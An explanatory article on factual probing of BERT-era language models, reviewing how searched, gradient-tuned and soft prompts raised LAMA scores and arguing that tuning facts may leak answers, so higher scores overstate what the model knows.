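# Optimized prompts in factual probing: does searching for a better prompt reveal what a language model knows, or put the answer there?

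## How fill-in-the-blank prompts came to measure what a model knows

Factual probing methods estimate how much factual information a language model has picked up in training. A researcher takes a list of facts, turns each into a sentence with a word missing, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counts how often the model's top-ranked word for the blank is correct. In *Give Me the Facts!*, a survey of the field, Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for interest in probing. How much a model knows helps explain how well it does on other tasks, and some researchers hope that people will be able to query a language model instead of a database.

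A model may answer differently when the same request is worded differently, so the number of facts it gets right depends on the prompt. From 2019, researchers began to search for the wording that produced the most right answers, first among ordinary English phrases and later among strings of tokens, and even of raw numbers, that no person would write. Scores rose, but it is less clear what the rise means, because a better prompt might draw out facts that a worse one missed, or it might supply some of the answers itself.

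Most of these experiments used BERT, a language model from 2018. Its smaller version, BERT-base, has 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by present standards. The experiments are dated, but the question they raised applies to current models, because researchers still judge what a model knows largely by what a prompt can get it to say.

### Tokens, embeddings and blanks

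Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 30,000 entries for BERT). It then replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned in training (768 numbers in BERT-base). The network transforms these lists layer by layer, then assigns a probability to every entry in the vocabulary. Since the network receives a prompt only as a sequence of embeddings, any sequence of 768-number lists can serve as a prompt for BERT-base, including one that corresponds to no text.

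BERT is a masked language model, trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides, so it can fill a blank anywhere in a sentence. A next-word model, the kind behind today's chatbots, predicts each word from the ones before it, so it is poorly suited to filling a blank at the start of a sentence.

### The LAMA test

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA ("language model analysis"), the benchmark on which most prompt searches were later scored. LAMA represents each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, place of birth, Florence). The paper defines a model as knowing a fact if it can predict the object in a cloze prompt, a sentence that expresses the fact with a blank in place of the object.

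LAMA draws on four collections of facts. The one relevant here covers 41 relations from Wikidata, a public database of facts linked to Wikipedia, with at most 1,000 triples for each relation and 34,039 in all. For each relation, the researchers wrote one template by hand, such as "[X] was born in ___", and replaced [X] with each subject in turn. They tested the model as released, without further training.

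The researchers used only objects that were a single token, because longer answers would have required them to choose extra settings, which would have obscured what they wanted to measure. They also had every model rank the same list of about 21,000 tokens, those shared by all the vocabularies in the study, because it is harder to put the right word first in a longer list.

Write $t_r(s)$ for the template of relation $r$ with subject $s$ filled in, and $V$ for the shared list of tokens. The model's answer is the token with the highest probability:

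$$\hat{o} = \arg\max_{v \in V} P(v \mid t_r(s))$$

The fact scores 1 if $\hat{o}$ is the object in the triple (the gold object) and 0 if it is anything else.

Some published examples show how harsh this rule is. For "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___", BERT-large, the larger BERT model, ranked Rome first and Florence second, with log probabilities that both round to −1.8, or about 17% each. The gold object was Florence, so the fact scored 0. The model also scored 0 on "English bulldog is a subclass of ___" because it ranked "dogs" far above "dog", and on the party of the politician Gordon Scholes because it ranked "Labour" above "Labor". BERT had the gold object in its top ten in around 60% of cases, so many of the facts that LAMA scores as 0 are near misses.

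### Two ways to average

For one relation, with a set $D_r$ of subject–object pairs, accuracy is the share of facts that score 1 (the bars count the members of a set):

$$A_r = \frac{|\{(s,o) \in D_r : \hat{o} = o\}|}{|D_r|}$$

The LAMA score is the mean of $A_r$ over the 41 relations. Later papers call it micro-averaged accuracy, because every fact within a relation counts equally. BERT-base scored 31.1% and BERT-large 32.3%. BERT-base's accuracy varied widely with the type of relation, from 68.0% on the two one-to-one relations (such as "capital of") to 32.4% on relations where many subjects can share an object (such as place of birth) and 24.7% on those where a subject can have many objects and an object many subjects (such as "shares border with").

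Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, pointed out that this average can be deceptively high. For the native-language relation, for example, more than half of the objects are French. Always guessing the most common object for each relation, regardless of the subject, would score 22.0%, only nine points below BERT-base.

Their remedy was a second figure, macro-averaged accuracy. It computes accuracy separately for each distinct object of a relation and then averages over the objects:

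$$A_r^{\text{macro}} = \frac{1}{|O_r|} \sum_{o' \in O_r} \frac{|\{(s,o') \in D_r : \hat{o} = o'\}|}{|\{(s,o') \in D_r\}|}$$

where $O_r$ is the set of distinct objects. Suppose a relation has 100 facts, 60 with the object French and 40 spread evenly over ten other languages. Always answering "French" earns 60% on the first average and one eleventh, about 9%, on the second. On LAMA the commonest-object guesser falls from 22.0% to 2.2%, while BERT-base falls only from 31.1% to 22.8%. So BERT was doing a good deal more than naming the commonest object. But the headline scores in the prompt-search papers are micro-averages, and 22% is the figure to hold them against.

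### Why the score looked like a lower bound

Petroni and his co-authors knew their templates were not the best possible. For some relations, they had found alternatives that did better and others that did worse. They therefore argued that LAMA measures a lower bound on what a model knows, and compared querying a model to querying a conventional database. If the database stores a relation as "works-for" and the user asks for "is-working-for", the query returns nothing, even if the records are complete.

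Jiang and colleagues took this as a reason to look for better prompts. Their opening example is "Obama is a ___ by profession", which is LAMA's prompt for occupations. "Obama worked as a ___" may do better, because a model learns facts from particular sentences, which may look very little like the test prompt. LAMA's own results include a possible case of this. When the subject was Paul Toungui, a politician, BERT-large's five most likely words for the blank before "by profession" were lawyer, journalist, teacher, doctor and physician. The score is 0 whether BERT-large never learned Toungui's occupation or did learn it but gave other answers because "by profession" favours the sort of job that people usually describe that way.

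A query about the maker of DirectX, a Microsoft product, shows the effect with the fact held constant. Given "DirectX is developed by ___", BERT ranked Intel above Microsoft. With "created" in place of "developed", Microsoft came first, and with "___ released the DirectX" it came first by a wider margin. A tester who had only the first sentence would have marked the fact as missing. (The win for "created" is a thin one, about 10.8% against 10.0%, and a fact that appears or vanishes with a change of verb is a fairly odd thing to call known.)

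Spelled out, the lower-bound argument runs like this:

1. If a model completes a cloze prompt correctly, the model holds the fact.
2. If it completes the prompt wrongly, the prompt may be to blame, so the miss doesn't show that the fact is absent.
3. The prompt itself adds no information about the test facts.
4. So the prompt that yields the most correct completions gives the tightest estimate of what the model holds.

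The conclusion follows by simple arithmetic. Let $K$ be the number of test facts that the model holds for some relation, and $C(t)$ the number it completes correctly with prompt $t$. Premises 1 and 3 together imply that $C(t) \leq K$ for every prompt, and premise 2 implies that the gap between them may be large. The largest $C(t)$ is therefore the closest to $K$ and still cannot exceed it, so a researcher can try a million prompts and keep the best one without overestimating $K$. But the inequality has to hold for the prompt that the search selects, which is a stronger assumption than that it holds for a typical sentence somebody might write.

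Premise 1 has always been open to some doubt. Petroni and his co-authors warned that BERT-large might be right for the wrong reasons, having learned only which objects tend to occur near which subjects. More recently, *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) cites evidence that models complete fill-in-the-blank sentences through statistical shortcuts, and that recall, shortcuts and guesswork use different mechanisms inside a model. A stricter standard is entity-specific recall, a correct answer that depends on what the model learned about this subject and would not follow from the subject's type or name alone. With a hand-written prompt, though, even a lucky guess comes from the model's own training. Premise 3 concerns a different danger, that a correct answer comes from whoever chose the prompt.

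### The same inference with current models

Cloze tests remain in use. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) argues for them, saying that question-and-answer tests measure fluency and style along with knowledge. It also describes BEAR, a newer probe that works with both kinds of model. BEAR writes a full statement for each candidate answer ("Balach Marri died in Afghanistan", "Balach Marri died in Iran") and compares the probability the model assigns to each whole statement.

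The lower-bound reasoning also applies to current models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model reproduces it in at least one of two contexts that resemble its training text, so one success is enough, as in premise 1. They count it as known only if the model answers all four of their questions about it, which vary the phrasing and ask in both directions (who played at this club, and where did this band play). The strongest models encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third. A wrong answer from a current model is thus weak evidence that the model never learned the fact, as in premise 2.

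Wording seems to matter less than it did for BERT, which was sensitive to a change of a single verb. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests comparing questions close to the source text with natural rephrasings, and found no significant difference. The failures clustered on rare facts and reversed questions. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) does find that phrasing can substantially change how far a model relies on memorised knowledge, but in a setting where the prompt also supplies information. People still routinely infer that a model holds a fact because some prompt produced the answer, and that inference still needs premise 3. In the Google study, the context was the source passage, cut off just before the answer, and the researchers chose facts that a reader could not guess from it.

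### Dante and John Donne

A hand-written template easily satisfies premise 3. "[X] was born in ___" is a shared prompt, the same for every subject, and it contains nobody's birthplace. A prompt search, however, needs a way to tell good prompts from bad ones, so it scores the candidates on known triples, called tuning facts.

Jiang and colleagues took their subject–object pairs from Wikidata, about 950 per relation on average, and made sure that none of them appeared in the test. This standard machine-learning precaution rules out the crudest failure, in which a prompt is tuned on the same answers later used to score it.

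The precaution is enough only if the tuning facts also give no indirect information about the test facts. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, stated this assumption, which earlier work had taken for granted: learning that Dante was born in Florence should not help you work out where John Donne was born. The assumption seems plausible, but it covers only facts of the same relation. Facts of different relations can help predict one another. Anyone who knows that Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, and that Honolulu is in the United States, can make a good guess at his nationality, and a separate line of research predicts missing database entries this way.

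If that is right, a prompt tuned on Dante and several hundred others can carry only general information into the test, such as which phrasing suits the model. Every extra correct answer is then one the model already held, and $C(t) \leq K$ still holds after the search. But the intuition comes from considering one birthplace at a time, while a search uses hundreds of them together. Zhong and her co-authors ask of the whole line of work, "Can we really interpret these probing results as a lower bound?"

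## How better prompts are found: mining, paraphrasing and gradient search

Prompt searches differ mainly in what they accept as a prompt, from English phrases to lists of numbers. BERT-base's score on LAMA rose from 31.1% with the hand-written prompts to about 51% as searches allowed a wider range of prompts.

### LPAQA: phrases from Wikipedia and from a translator

Jiang and colleagues built a collection of English prompts called LPAQA (LM Prompt And Query Archive). For each relation, they took some candidate prompts from Wikipedia sentences that contain both the subject and the object of a known pair, assuming that such a sentence probably states the relation. They kept only the words between the two names, so "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" became "[X] was born in ___".

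That rule fails on "The capital of France is Paris", where only "is" comes between the names. So the method also runs a parser, a program that identifies the grammatical dependencies between words. It finds the shortest chain of dependencies linking the two names (France, of, capital, is, Paris) and keeps everything from the leftmost word of the chain to the rightmost, which gives "capital of [X] is ___". The researchers discarded prompts that were longer than ten words or contained only punctuation and very common words, then kept the 40 most frequent for each relation.

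The other candidates came from machine translation. A translation model puts an existing prompt $t_0$ into German in seven ways, and a second model puts each German version $g$ back into English in seven ways. This produces 49 candidates, which the method ranks by the probability of the round trip:

$$\text{score}(t) = P(g \mid t_0) \cdot P(t \mid g)$$

Again, the top 40 are kept. A prompt such as "[X] shares a border with ___" might come back as "[X] has a common border with ___" or "[X] adjoins ___".

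The simplest way to choose among the candidate prompts is to run each one on the tuning facts and keep the most accurate. With one prompt per relation, this raised BERT-base's accuracy from 31.1% to 34.1% and BERT-large's from 32.3% to 39.4%. Changing a single word could raise accuracy on a relation substantially. Replacing "[X] plays in ___ position" with "[X] plays at ___ position" added 23.2 points on that relation, and replacing "was created in" with "was made in" added 10.8 points on country of origin.

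For BERT-base, though, the single-prompt gain disappears under macro-averaging, which gives rare answers as much weight as common ones. The best single prompts score 22.8%, the same as the hand-written ones. This suggests that the three extra points came mostly from common answers. BERT-large keeps some of its gain, rising from 25.7% to 28.1%.

### Combining several prompts

A model may have met different facts in different phrasings, so Jiang and colleagues also combined prompts. Their simplest combination averages the log probabilities that the $n$ best prompts give to each candidate word $v$:

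$$\text{score}(v) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(v \mid t_i(s))$$

In the DirectX example, where "Microsoft" is the gold object, averaging overrules the hand-written prompt (the first in the table).

| Prompt | Microsoft | Intel |
|---|---|---|
| DirectX is developed by ___ | −2.21 | −1.06 |
| DirectX is created by ___ | −2.23 | −2.30 |
| ___ released the DirectX | −1.77 | at most −3.19 |
| Average | −2.07 | at most −2.18 |

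Intel is not among the top five words for the last prompt, and the fifth word has a log probability of −3.19, so Intel's cannot be higher. Microsoft therefore has the highest average, whatever Intel's exact figure is.

Averaging the probabilities themselves would put Microsoft behind Intel. Microsoft's three probabilities average 12.9%, while Intel's average at least 14.9%, because the hand-written prompt alone gives Intel about 35%. One confident mistake can therefore outweigh two correct answers. Averaging logs penalises any word that even one prompt makes very unlikely, and Jiang and colleagues suggest this is why it did better in their tests.

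Their best method gives each prompt its own weight $w_i$:

$$\text{score}(v) = \sum_{i} w_i \log P(v \mid t_i(s)), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

An optimizer adjusts the numbers $\theta_i$ to raise the probability of the gold objects in the tuning facts, and the formula keeps the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. On the manufacturer relation, "___ introduced the [X]" received a weight of 0.594 and "___ announced the [X]" received 0.286. Weighted ensembles of mined and hand-written prompts brought BERT-base to 39.6%, the highest LPAQA score for that model. The macro-average rose by 3.8 points, compared with 8.5 on the headline measure.

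Some of the weighted prompts do more than change a verb and seem to hint at the answer. For religion, "___ tirthankara [X]" received a weight of 0.190. The phrase is readable English from Wikipedia, but a tirthankara is a revered teacher in Jainism, so it fits one answer and hardly any other.

Jiang and colleagues also found that BERT-base got 52.6% of facts right with at least one of the candidate prompts. They present this as a ceiling on what better ways of combining the same prompts could achieve. It would be a poor estimate of what BERT knows, because trying dozens of prompts on one fact gives the model dozens of guesses.

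They also tried searching beyond ready-made phrases. Gradient-guided search was unstable in preliminary experiments and often produced unnatural English, so they used a simpler procedure that blanks out one word of a prompt at a time and inserts the word to which BERT assigns the highest average probability across the tuning facts, with subject and object filled in. The "at least one prompt" figure rose from 47.9% to 50.8%, but the weighted ensemble fell from 38.1% to 37.5%. The researchers suspected that some of the rewritten prompts were overfitted to the tuning facts and left the procedure out of the final method.

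### AutoPrompt: any string of tokens

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AUTOPROMPT*, gave up on readable English and got gradient search to work. Their prompts for facts all have the same form, the subject followed by $m$ "trigger" tokens and the blank:

$$[X]\;\; T_1\;\; T_2\; \ldots\; T_m\;\; \_\_\_$$

Each relation has its own triggers, shared by all its subjects. The search may use almost any token in the vocabulary, but Shin and colleagues excluded proper nouns and every token that is a gold object in the tuning facts, to stop the search from "cheating" by putting common answers in the prompt.

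Trying every token in even one position would mean running BERT about 30,000 times on each batch of facts. AutoPrompt uses a gradient to narrow the field. Let $e_j$ be the embedding of the token now in position $j$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the gold object's log probability with respect to $e_j$. In BERT-base, $g$ is a list of 768 numbers, one for each number in the embedding, which gives the rate at which the log probability changes as that number increases. If token $w$, with embedding $e_w$, replaces the current token, the change in log probability is roughly

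$$\Delta \approx (e_w - e_j) \cdot g$$

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. Since $e_j \cdot g$ is the same for every possible replacement, ranking tokens by $e_w \cdot g$ ranks them by estimated gain. The full search goes as follows:

1. Fill all the trigger positions with BERT's own blank symbol.
2. Run the model forward and backward on a batch of tuning facts to get the gradient at one trigger position.
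3. Rank the permitted tokens by $e_w \cdot g$ and shortlist the top $k$.
4. Insert each shortlisted token in turn, run the model on a separate batch, and keep the prompt that gives the gold objects the highest probability.
5. Score the new prompt on some held-back facts, and repeat. At the end, return the prompt that scored best on those facts at any point.

Step 4 matters because the gradient gives the slope only at the current embedding, and another token's embedding may be far away. As a small example with invented numbers, suppose embeddings have two dimensions instead of 768, the prompt is "Dante house ___", and the gold object, Florence, has a log probability of −3.0 (about 5%). Let the gradient at "house" be $g = (2, -1)$.

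| Token | Embedding | $e_w \cdot g$ | Estimated change | Change when tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| house (current) | (0.1, 0.3) | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| near | (0.6, −0.1) | 1.3 | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| in | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.8 | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| blue | (0.2, 0.6) | −0.2 | −0.1 | not tried |

With a shortlist of two, the search tries "near" and "in". "Near" has the better estimate, but "in" does better when BERT runs on it, so the prompt becomes "Dante in ___" and the probability of Florence rises to about 11%. With a real vocabulary and a shortlist of ten, using the gradient takes one forward-and-backward pass and ten trial runs, instead of about 30,000 trial runs.

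Shin and colleagues gathered up to 1,000 facts per relation, none of them in the LAMA test, and held back a fifth for step 5. BERT-base scored 43.3% with seven trigger tokens and 42.9% with five. One AutoPrompt prompt per relation beat LPAQA's weighted ensembles by almost four points. When Zhong and colleagues re-scored the released five-token prompts, they got 42.2%. They suspected that the two papers had used different vocabulary lists. Their 42.2% is the figure to compare with the later results.

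Shin and colleagues also tested the prompts on facts from the same collection as the tuning facts. The hand-written prompts scored lower than in the first test (26.4%) and AutoPrompt scored higher (45.6%), so the gain grew from about 12 points to about 19. This is weak evidence that AutoPrompt's prompts had picked up something about the collection, since phrasing that only suited BERT would have no obvious reason to help more with one collection than with the other. The evidence is weak because the lower starting score also left more room for improvement.

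### What the unreadable prompts contain

AutoPrompt's prompt for native language is "[X]PA communerug speaks proper ___", and its prompt for place of death is "[X] reorganizationotype photographic studio in ___". Both prompts are gibberish, but each ends with a word or two that would make sense before the answer.

This seems to be typical. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023) measured accuracy after deleting each token of a five-token prompt in turn, and found that the most informative tokens for BERT-base were near the end. *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) studied machine-generated prompts for six models and also found that the last token is often intelligible and strongly affects the output. Some of the earlier tokens can be removed without loss, and are probably there only because the search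 has to fill a fixed number of positions. Others are filler that unrelated words could replace, and the rest are keywords loosely connected with the output.

The keywords make it hard to tell how a prompt helps. "Speaks" before a blank indicates that the answer is a language, as a hand-written prompt would. But a keyword can also make some answers more likely than others, and a filter that removes only proper nouns and gold objects does not prevent this.

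Researchers have since adapted gradient search to next-word models. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) cites a 2024 version that produces coherent sentences instead of arbitrary tokens.

### OptiPrompt: any vectors

AutoPrompt's search was limited to tokens in BERT's vocabulary, a restriction that Zhong and colleagues considered artificial. They pointed out that AutoPrompt's prompts are barely readable, although readability is the usual argument for using tokens. Their method, OptiPrompt, creates a soft prompt by keeping AutoPrompt's template and replacing the trigger tokens with free vectors $V_1, \ldots, V_m$, each with 768 numbers in BERT-base.

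The search minimizes the average negative log probability of the gold object. Writing $E_r$ for the tuning facts of relation $r$,

$$\mathcal{L}_r = -\frac{1}{|E_r|} \sum_{(s,o) \in E_r} \log P(o \mid t_r(s))$$

All of BERT's own parameters stay fixed. At each step, the search moves every prompt vector slightly in the direction that reduces the loss:

$$V_i \leftarrow V_i - \eta\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_r}{\partial V_i}$$

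where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. (The optimizer that the researchers used, Adam, also adapts the step size for each number.) This uses much the same gradient as AutoPrompt, but there is no need for a shortlist or a re-check, because the vector can move a short distance instead of jumping to another token. Zhong and colleagues used the facts that Shin and colleagues had collected, generally 800 per relation for tuning and 200 for checking. Ten passes through 800 facts in batches of 16 come to 500 small steps.

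OptiPrompt scored 47.6% when its search started from five random vectors and 48.1% when it started from ten. It scored 48.6% when the search started from LAMA's hand-written prompt, with each word replaced by a vector in the same position that initially equaled the word's embedding. This last score is 6.4 points above AutoPrompt's on the same test.

The relation "country of citizenship" shows how the prompt changed from one method to the next.

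| Method | Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written (LAMA) | [X] is ___ citizen | 0.0% |
| LPAQA | [X] is a citizen of ___ | 41.5% |
| AutoPrompt | [X] m³ badminton pieces internationally representing ___ | 45.8% |
| OptiPrompt | [X] $V_1$ ___ $V_2$, starting from "is" and "citizen" | 47.1% |

Accuracy was zero because the words "is ___ citizen" call for an adjective, while the gold objects are names of countries. Asked about Jens Evensen, whose gold object is Norway, BERT answered "Danish". LPAQA's rewording fixes the grammar and raises accuracy by more than 40 points. The most common country accounts for only about a tenth of the test facts, so BERT cannot have gained most of those points by repeating one answer. Here a better prompt brought out information that a bad one had hidden. Nearly all of the improvement came from ordinary English, and abandoning English added less than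 six points.

### Mixtures of soft prompts

Qin and Eisner (2021), in *Learning How to Ask*, developed soft prompts independently and at about the same time. They give the example of "[X] performed until his death in ___", a prompt for date of death. It may work for the singer Cab Calloway, but it suits the painter Mary Cassatt badly because "performed" doesn't fit her occupation and "his" doesn't fit her sex. If the vectors for those two words can move away from the exact words, the prompt can keep the part of their meaning that signals a death date and lose the rest.

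Another remedy is to have several prompts, one with "performed" and another with "painted". Qin and Eisner therefore tuned a whole set of soft prompts for each relation, together with a weight $p(t \mid r)$ for each prompt:

$$P(o \mid s, r) = \sum_{t} p(t \mid r)\, P(o \mid t(s))$$

The search adjusts the vectors and weights together to maximize the log of this probability, summed over the tuning facts. Unlike LPAQA's ensemble, which averages log probabilities, the mixture averages the probabilities themselves, so a prompt that works badly for some subjects can still contribute by working very well for others.

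The "deep" version of the method also adjusts vectors inside the network. BERT-base transforms each token's vector in twelve successive layers, and the search can adjust the prompt's vectors at every layer as well as at the input. For a prompt of six vectors, this raises the number of adjustable values from 4,608 to 59,904.

The deep version, starting from prompts mined by LPAQA, brought BERT-base to 50.7%. Most of the improvement came from tuning the vectors. On BERT-large, tuning only the weights raised the score from 39.4% to 40.0%, tuning only the vectors raised it to 50.7%, and tuning both raised it to 51.0%.

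Qin and Eisner then replaced every word of the mined prompts with a random vector. These prompts scored 0.7% before tuning and 48.1% after it, so the original wording, mined from Wikipedia, added only 2.6 points. They concluded that knowledge in language models is easy to elicit. But when the search started from random vectors, its only guide was the tuning facts, which contain the answers to about a thousand questions of the same kind.

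An appendix to the paper reports a test in which no object in the test facts is also an object in the tuning facts. With BERT-base, LPAQA's prompts scored 18.9% on this test and soft prompts scored 23.0%, a gain of 4.1 points, compared with 16.6 when objects could overlap. The two gains aren't strictly comparable, because the test facts differ and are evidently harder. But the 4.1-point gain cannot have come from a preference for objects seen during tuning, so it is better evidence of recall than the 16.6-point gain.

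### PromptGen: a new prompt for each subject

Qin and Eisner also tried letting the mixture weights depend on the subject. This made little difference because training produced weights that did not vary with the subject. In *PromptGen*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2022) used another language model, BART, to write a new prompt for every subject.

BART receives the hand-written prompt with the subject filled in. For each position in the new prompt, it assigns a probability to every token that the two models share. BERT receives the average of the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities, so the gradient can pass through BERT and back into BART. Training keeps BERT's parameters fixed and changes BART's until BERT predicts the gold objects from BART's prompts.

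BART has also read about the subjects, and this is a serious problem for a test of BERT. If BART picked up in its own training that Obama was born in Hawaii, it can put "Hawaii" in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing the subject in each finished prompt with the word "None" and penalising BART whenever BERT still gave the gold object a high probability. The total loss is

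$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{facts}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{None}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{facts}}$ has the same form as OptiPrompt's loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{None}}$ is the average log probability of the gold object after the replacement, and $\alpha$ sets how much the penalty counts.

Without the penalty, BERT scored 49.7% with the real subject and 48.1% with "None" in its place. The subject barely affected the score because the prompt already supplied the answer. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the score on real subjects was 51.0%, the highest of any method here, and the "None" score fell to zero.

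The zero may be weaker evidence that the constraint works than Zhang and colleagues take it to be. A prompt with no hint should still produce the gold object sometimes, because some objects are very common. A score of exactly zero suggests that BART learned to write prompts that fail on the word "None", since the loss directly rewards that failure. Such a prompt could still contain a hint that works only with a real name. On the musical-instrument relation, for instance, AutoPrompt's shared prompt led BERT to answer "piano" for the guitarist Joe Pass, while PromptGen's prompt for him ("and not violin yeah much like majority depending Resources") led it to "guitar". The output doesn't show whether that answer came from BERT or BART.

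### Where the hand-written prompts stayed ahead

More freedom did not help on the two relations about capital cities, where the hand-written prompts remained the best, as these BERT-base scores show.

| Method | All 41 relations | Capitals (2 relations) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 31.1% | 68.0% |
| LPAQA, one prompt | 34.1% | 65.0% |
| AutoPrompt, five tokens | 42.2% | 58.0% |
| OptiPrompt, hand-written start | 48.6% | 59.6% |
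| PromptGen | 51.0% | 54.8% |

OptiPrompt's result is odd because its search started from the hand-written prompt and ended with a worse one. Zhong and colleagues speculated that very few prompts work well for capitals and that gradient search has trouble finding them. Zhang and colleagues suggested that people express the relation in so few ways that the hand-written prompt is hard to improve.

A shortage of tuning facts may also have contributed. Shin and colleagues had only 310 for "capital of", the fewest for any relation, and OptiPrompt lost 17 points on it (from 73.8% to 56.7%). On the reverse relation, where the prompt gives the country or region and the model must name its capital, they had 1,000 facts and OptiPrompt lost less than a point. Favouring a common answer also doesn't help with capitals, since always naming the most common object scores 1.8%.

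Scores for place of birth, the relation in the Dante example, also hardly changed. The hand-written prompt scored 21.1%, AutoPrompt 19.5%, OptiPrompt 20.6% and PromptGen 22.8%. If the searches had been uncovering many hidden facts about individuals, these scores would probably have risen more.

### What the researchers concluded about BERT

Most of the researchers took the higher scores as evidence of what BERT knows. Jiang and colleagues described their score of 39.6% as a tighter lower bound on what language models know. Shin and colleagues wrote that AutoPrompt demonstrated "that BERT contains more factual knowledge than previously estimated". Qin and Eisner concluded that language models know more than anyone had realized, and that researchers "just had to find the right ways to ask".

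Wording alone can hide knowledge. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) provides an example that involves no prompt search. It tested BLOOMZ-560m, a small model trained to follow instructions, on LAMA facts. The gold object was among the model's top three answers 19.9% of the time with LAMA's templates, and 45.9% of the time when the templates were rewritten as ordinary questions such as "Where was [X] born?". Such a question contains no information about anyone's birthplace, so the extra correct answers must have come from the model.

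Such repairs may not need much searching for recent models. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of factual recall in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, adjusted its instructions only until the models reliably named the right kind of thing, such as a person for "married to". It found that further changes made no meaningful difference to performance.

Shin and colleagues had a more specific reason for trusting a searched prompt. At the time, researchers often tested a model's knowledge by training a small classifier on its internal activations. The classifier has its own parameters, so it can learn the task from its training data and make the model look better informed than it is. Shin and colleagues argued that a prompt adds no large set of parameters and so gives a lower bound on what the model knows. This argument holds for a prompt that someone writes without looking at the answers. But AutoPrompt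 uses hundreds of answers to guide its search for trigger tokens, and OptiPrompt's vectors are trained parameters, 3,840 of them in a five-vector prompt for BERT-base. The objection to classifiers applies to both methods, though how serious it is depends on how much a prompt can learn from the facts used to tune it.

Shin and colleagues reported a symptom of this among AutoPrompt's limitations. When one answer dominates the tuning data, the prompt often just makes that answer more likely. Zhong and colleagues got still higher scores with OptiPrompt but declined to conclude that BERT held 6.4% more facts than previously thought. Both OptiPrompt and the prompts it beat had been trained on facts from Wikidata.

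## What the tuning facts give away about the test facts

No subject–object pair appears in both the tuning facts and the test facts. But the two sets cover the same relations and come from closely related data, so an answer that is very common in one is likely to be common in the other. Zhong and colleagues tested how much this helps by predicting LAMA's facts from the tuning facts alone, without a language model.

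### Guessing by counting

Their simplest predictor, the class prior, ignores the subject. For each relation $r$ it always gives the majority label, the object that occurs most often in the tuning facts:

$$\hat{o} = \arg\max_o P(o \mid r)$$

This gets 17.3% of LAMA right. (The 22.0% guesser does better because it gives the commonest answer in the test facts, which isn't always the commonest in the tuning facts.)

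The other predictor, a Naive Bayes classifier, also uses the tokens $w_1, \ldots, w_n$ of the subject's name. It favours objects that are common and whose other subjects have similar names:

$$\hat{o} = \arg\max_o P(o \mid r) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid o), \qquad P(w_i \mid o) = \frac{\text{count}(o, w_i) + 1}{\sum_{w \in V} (\text{count}(o, w) + 1)}$$

Here $\text{count}(o, w)$ is the number of times token $w$ occurs in the names of tuning subjects with object $o$, and $V$ is the vocabulary. Adding one to every count prevents a single unfamiliar token from reducing an object's score to zero. (Zhong and her co-authors write the last factor as $P(o \mid w_i)$, but their formula divides by a sum over tokens, so it gives the probability of the token given the object.)

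Here is an example with invented numbers, about a car called the BMW E9. Suppose 20% of the tuning facts for "manufacturer" have the object Honda and 5% have BMW. The names of Honda's products contain 60 tokens, none of them "BMW", and the names of BMW's products contain 15, five of them "BMW". The vocabulary has 1,000 tokens.

| | Honda | BMW |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tuning facts | 0.20 | 0.05 |
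| Smoothed frequency of "BMW" in names | 1/1,060 | 6/1,015 |
| Product | 0.00019 | 0.00030 |

Honda starts with a four-to-one lead, but the token "BMW" favours BMW by more than six to one. The token "E9" hasn't appeared with either make, so it makes almost no difference. The classifier therefore predicts BMW without having seen a fact about the E9, as the real classifier did.

Naive Bayes scored 24.6% on LAMA, less than seven points below BERT-base with the hand-written prompts, although the two may be right about different facts. On some relations, nearly every answer can be predicted from the subject's name.

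| Relation | Class prior | Naive Bayes | BERT-base, hand-written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 41 | 17.3% | 24.6% | 31.1% |
| Member of | 2.2% | 59.6% | 67.1% |
| Manufacturer | 8.9% | 62.0% | 85.5% |
| Capitals (2 relations) | 0.2% | 0.3% | 68.0% |

For "member of", the classifier seems to have learned that anything with "football" in its name, such as the Ghana Football Association, belongs to FIFA. For the relations about capitals, the tuning facts reveal almost nothing about the test facts, and the searched prompts also did worse than the hand-written ones.

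Other relations are easy because a single answer dominates. About 60% of the answers for native language are French, and 72% for continent are Antarctica. With the hand-written prompt, BERT-base scored 25.4% on continent, while always answering "Antarctica" would have scored 72%. AutoPrompt raised BERT's score to 78.6%, but it also led BERT to place Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica.

The Dante assumption therefore fails, because you can infer a good deal about the next such fact from a thousand facts about continents, even though you can infer nothing about John Donne's birthplace from Dante's alone.

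### Helpful names

BERT can use names to guess answers even without tuning facts, because its training text contained many names. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) compares it to a quiz contestant who correctly says that the actor Jean Marais speaks French, then says that Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, speaks Italian. The second answer makes you doubt that the contestant knew the first. BERT-base gave both of these answers. It also answered Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and Albanian for Orane Demazis, both French-speaking actors.

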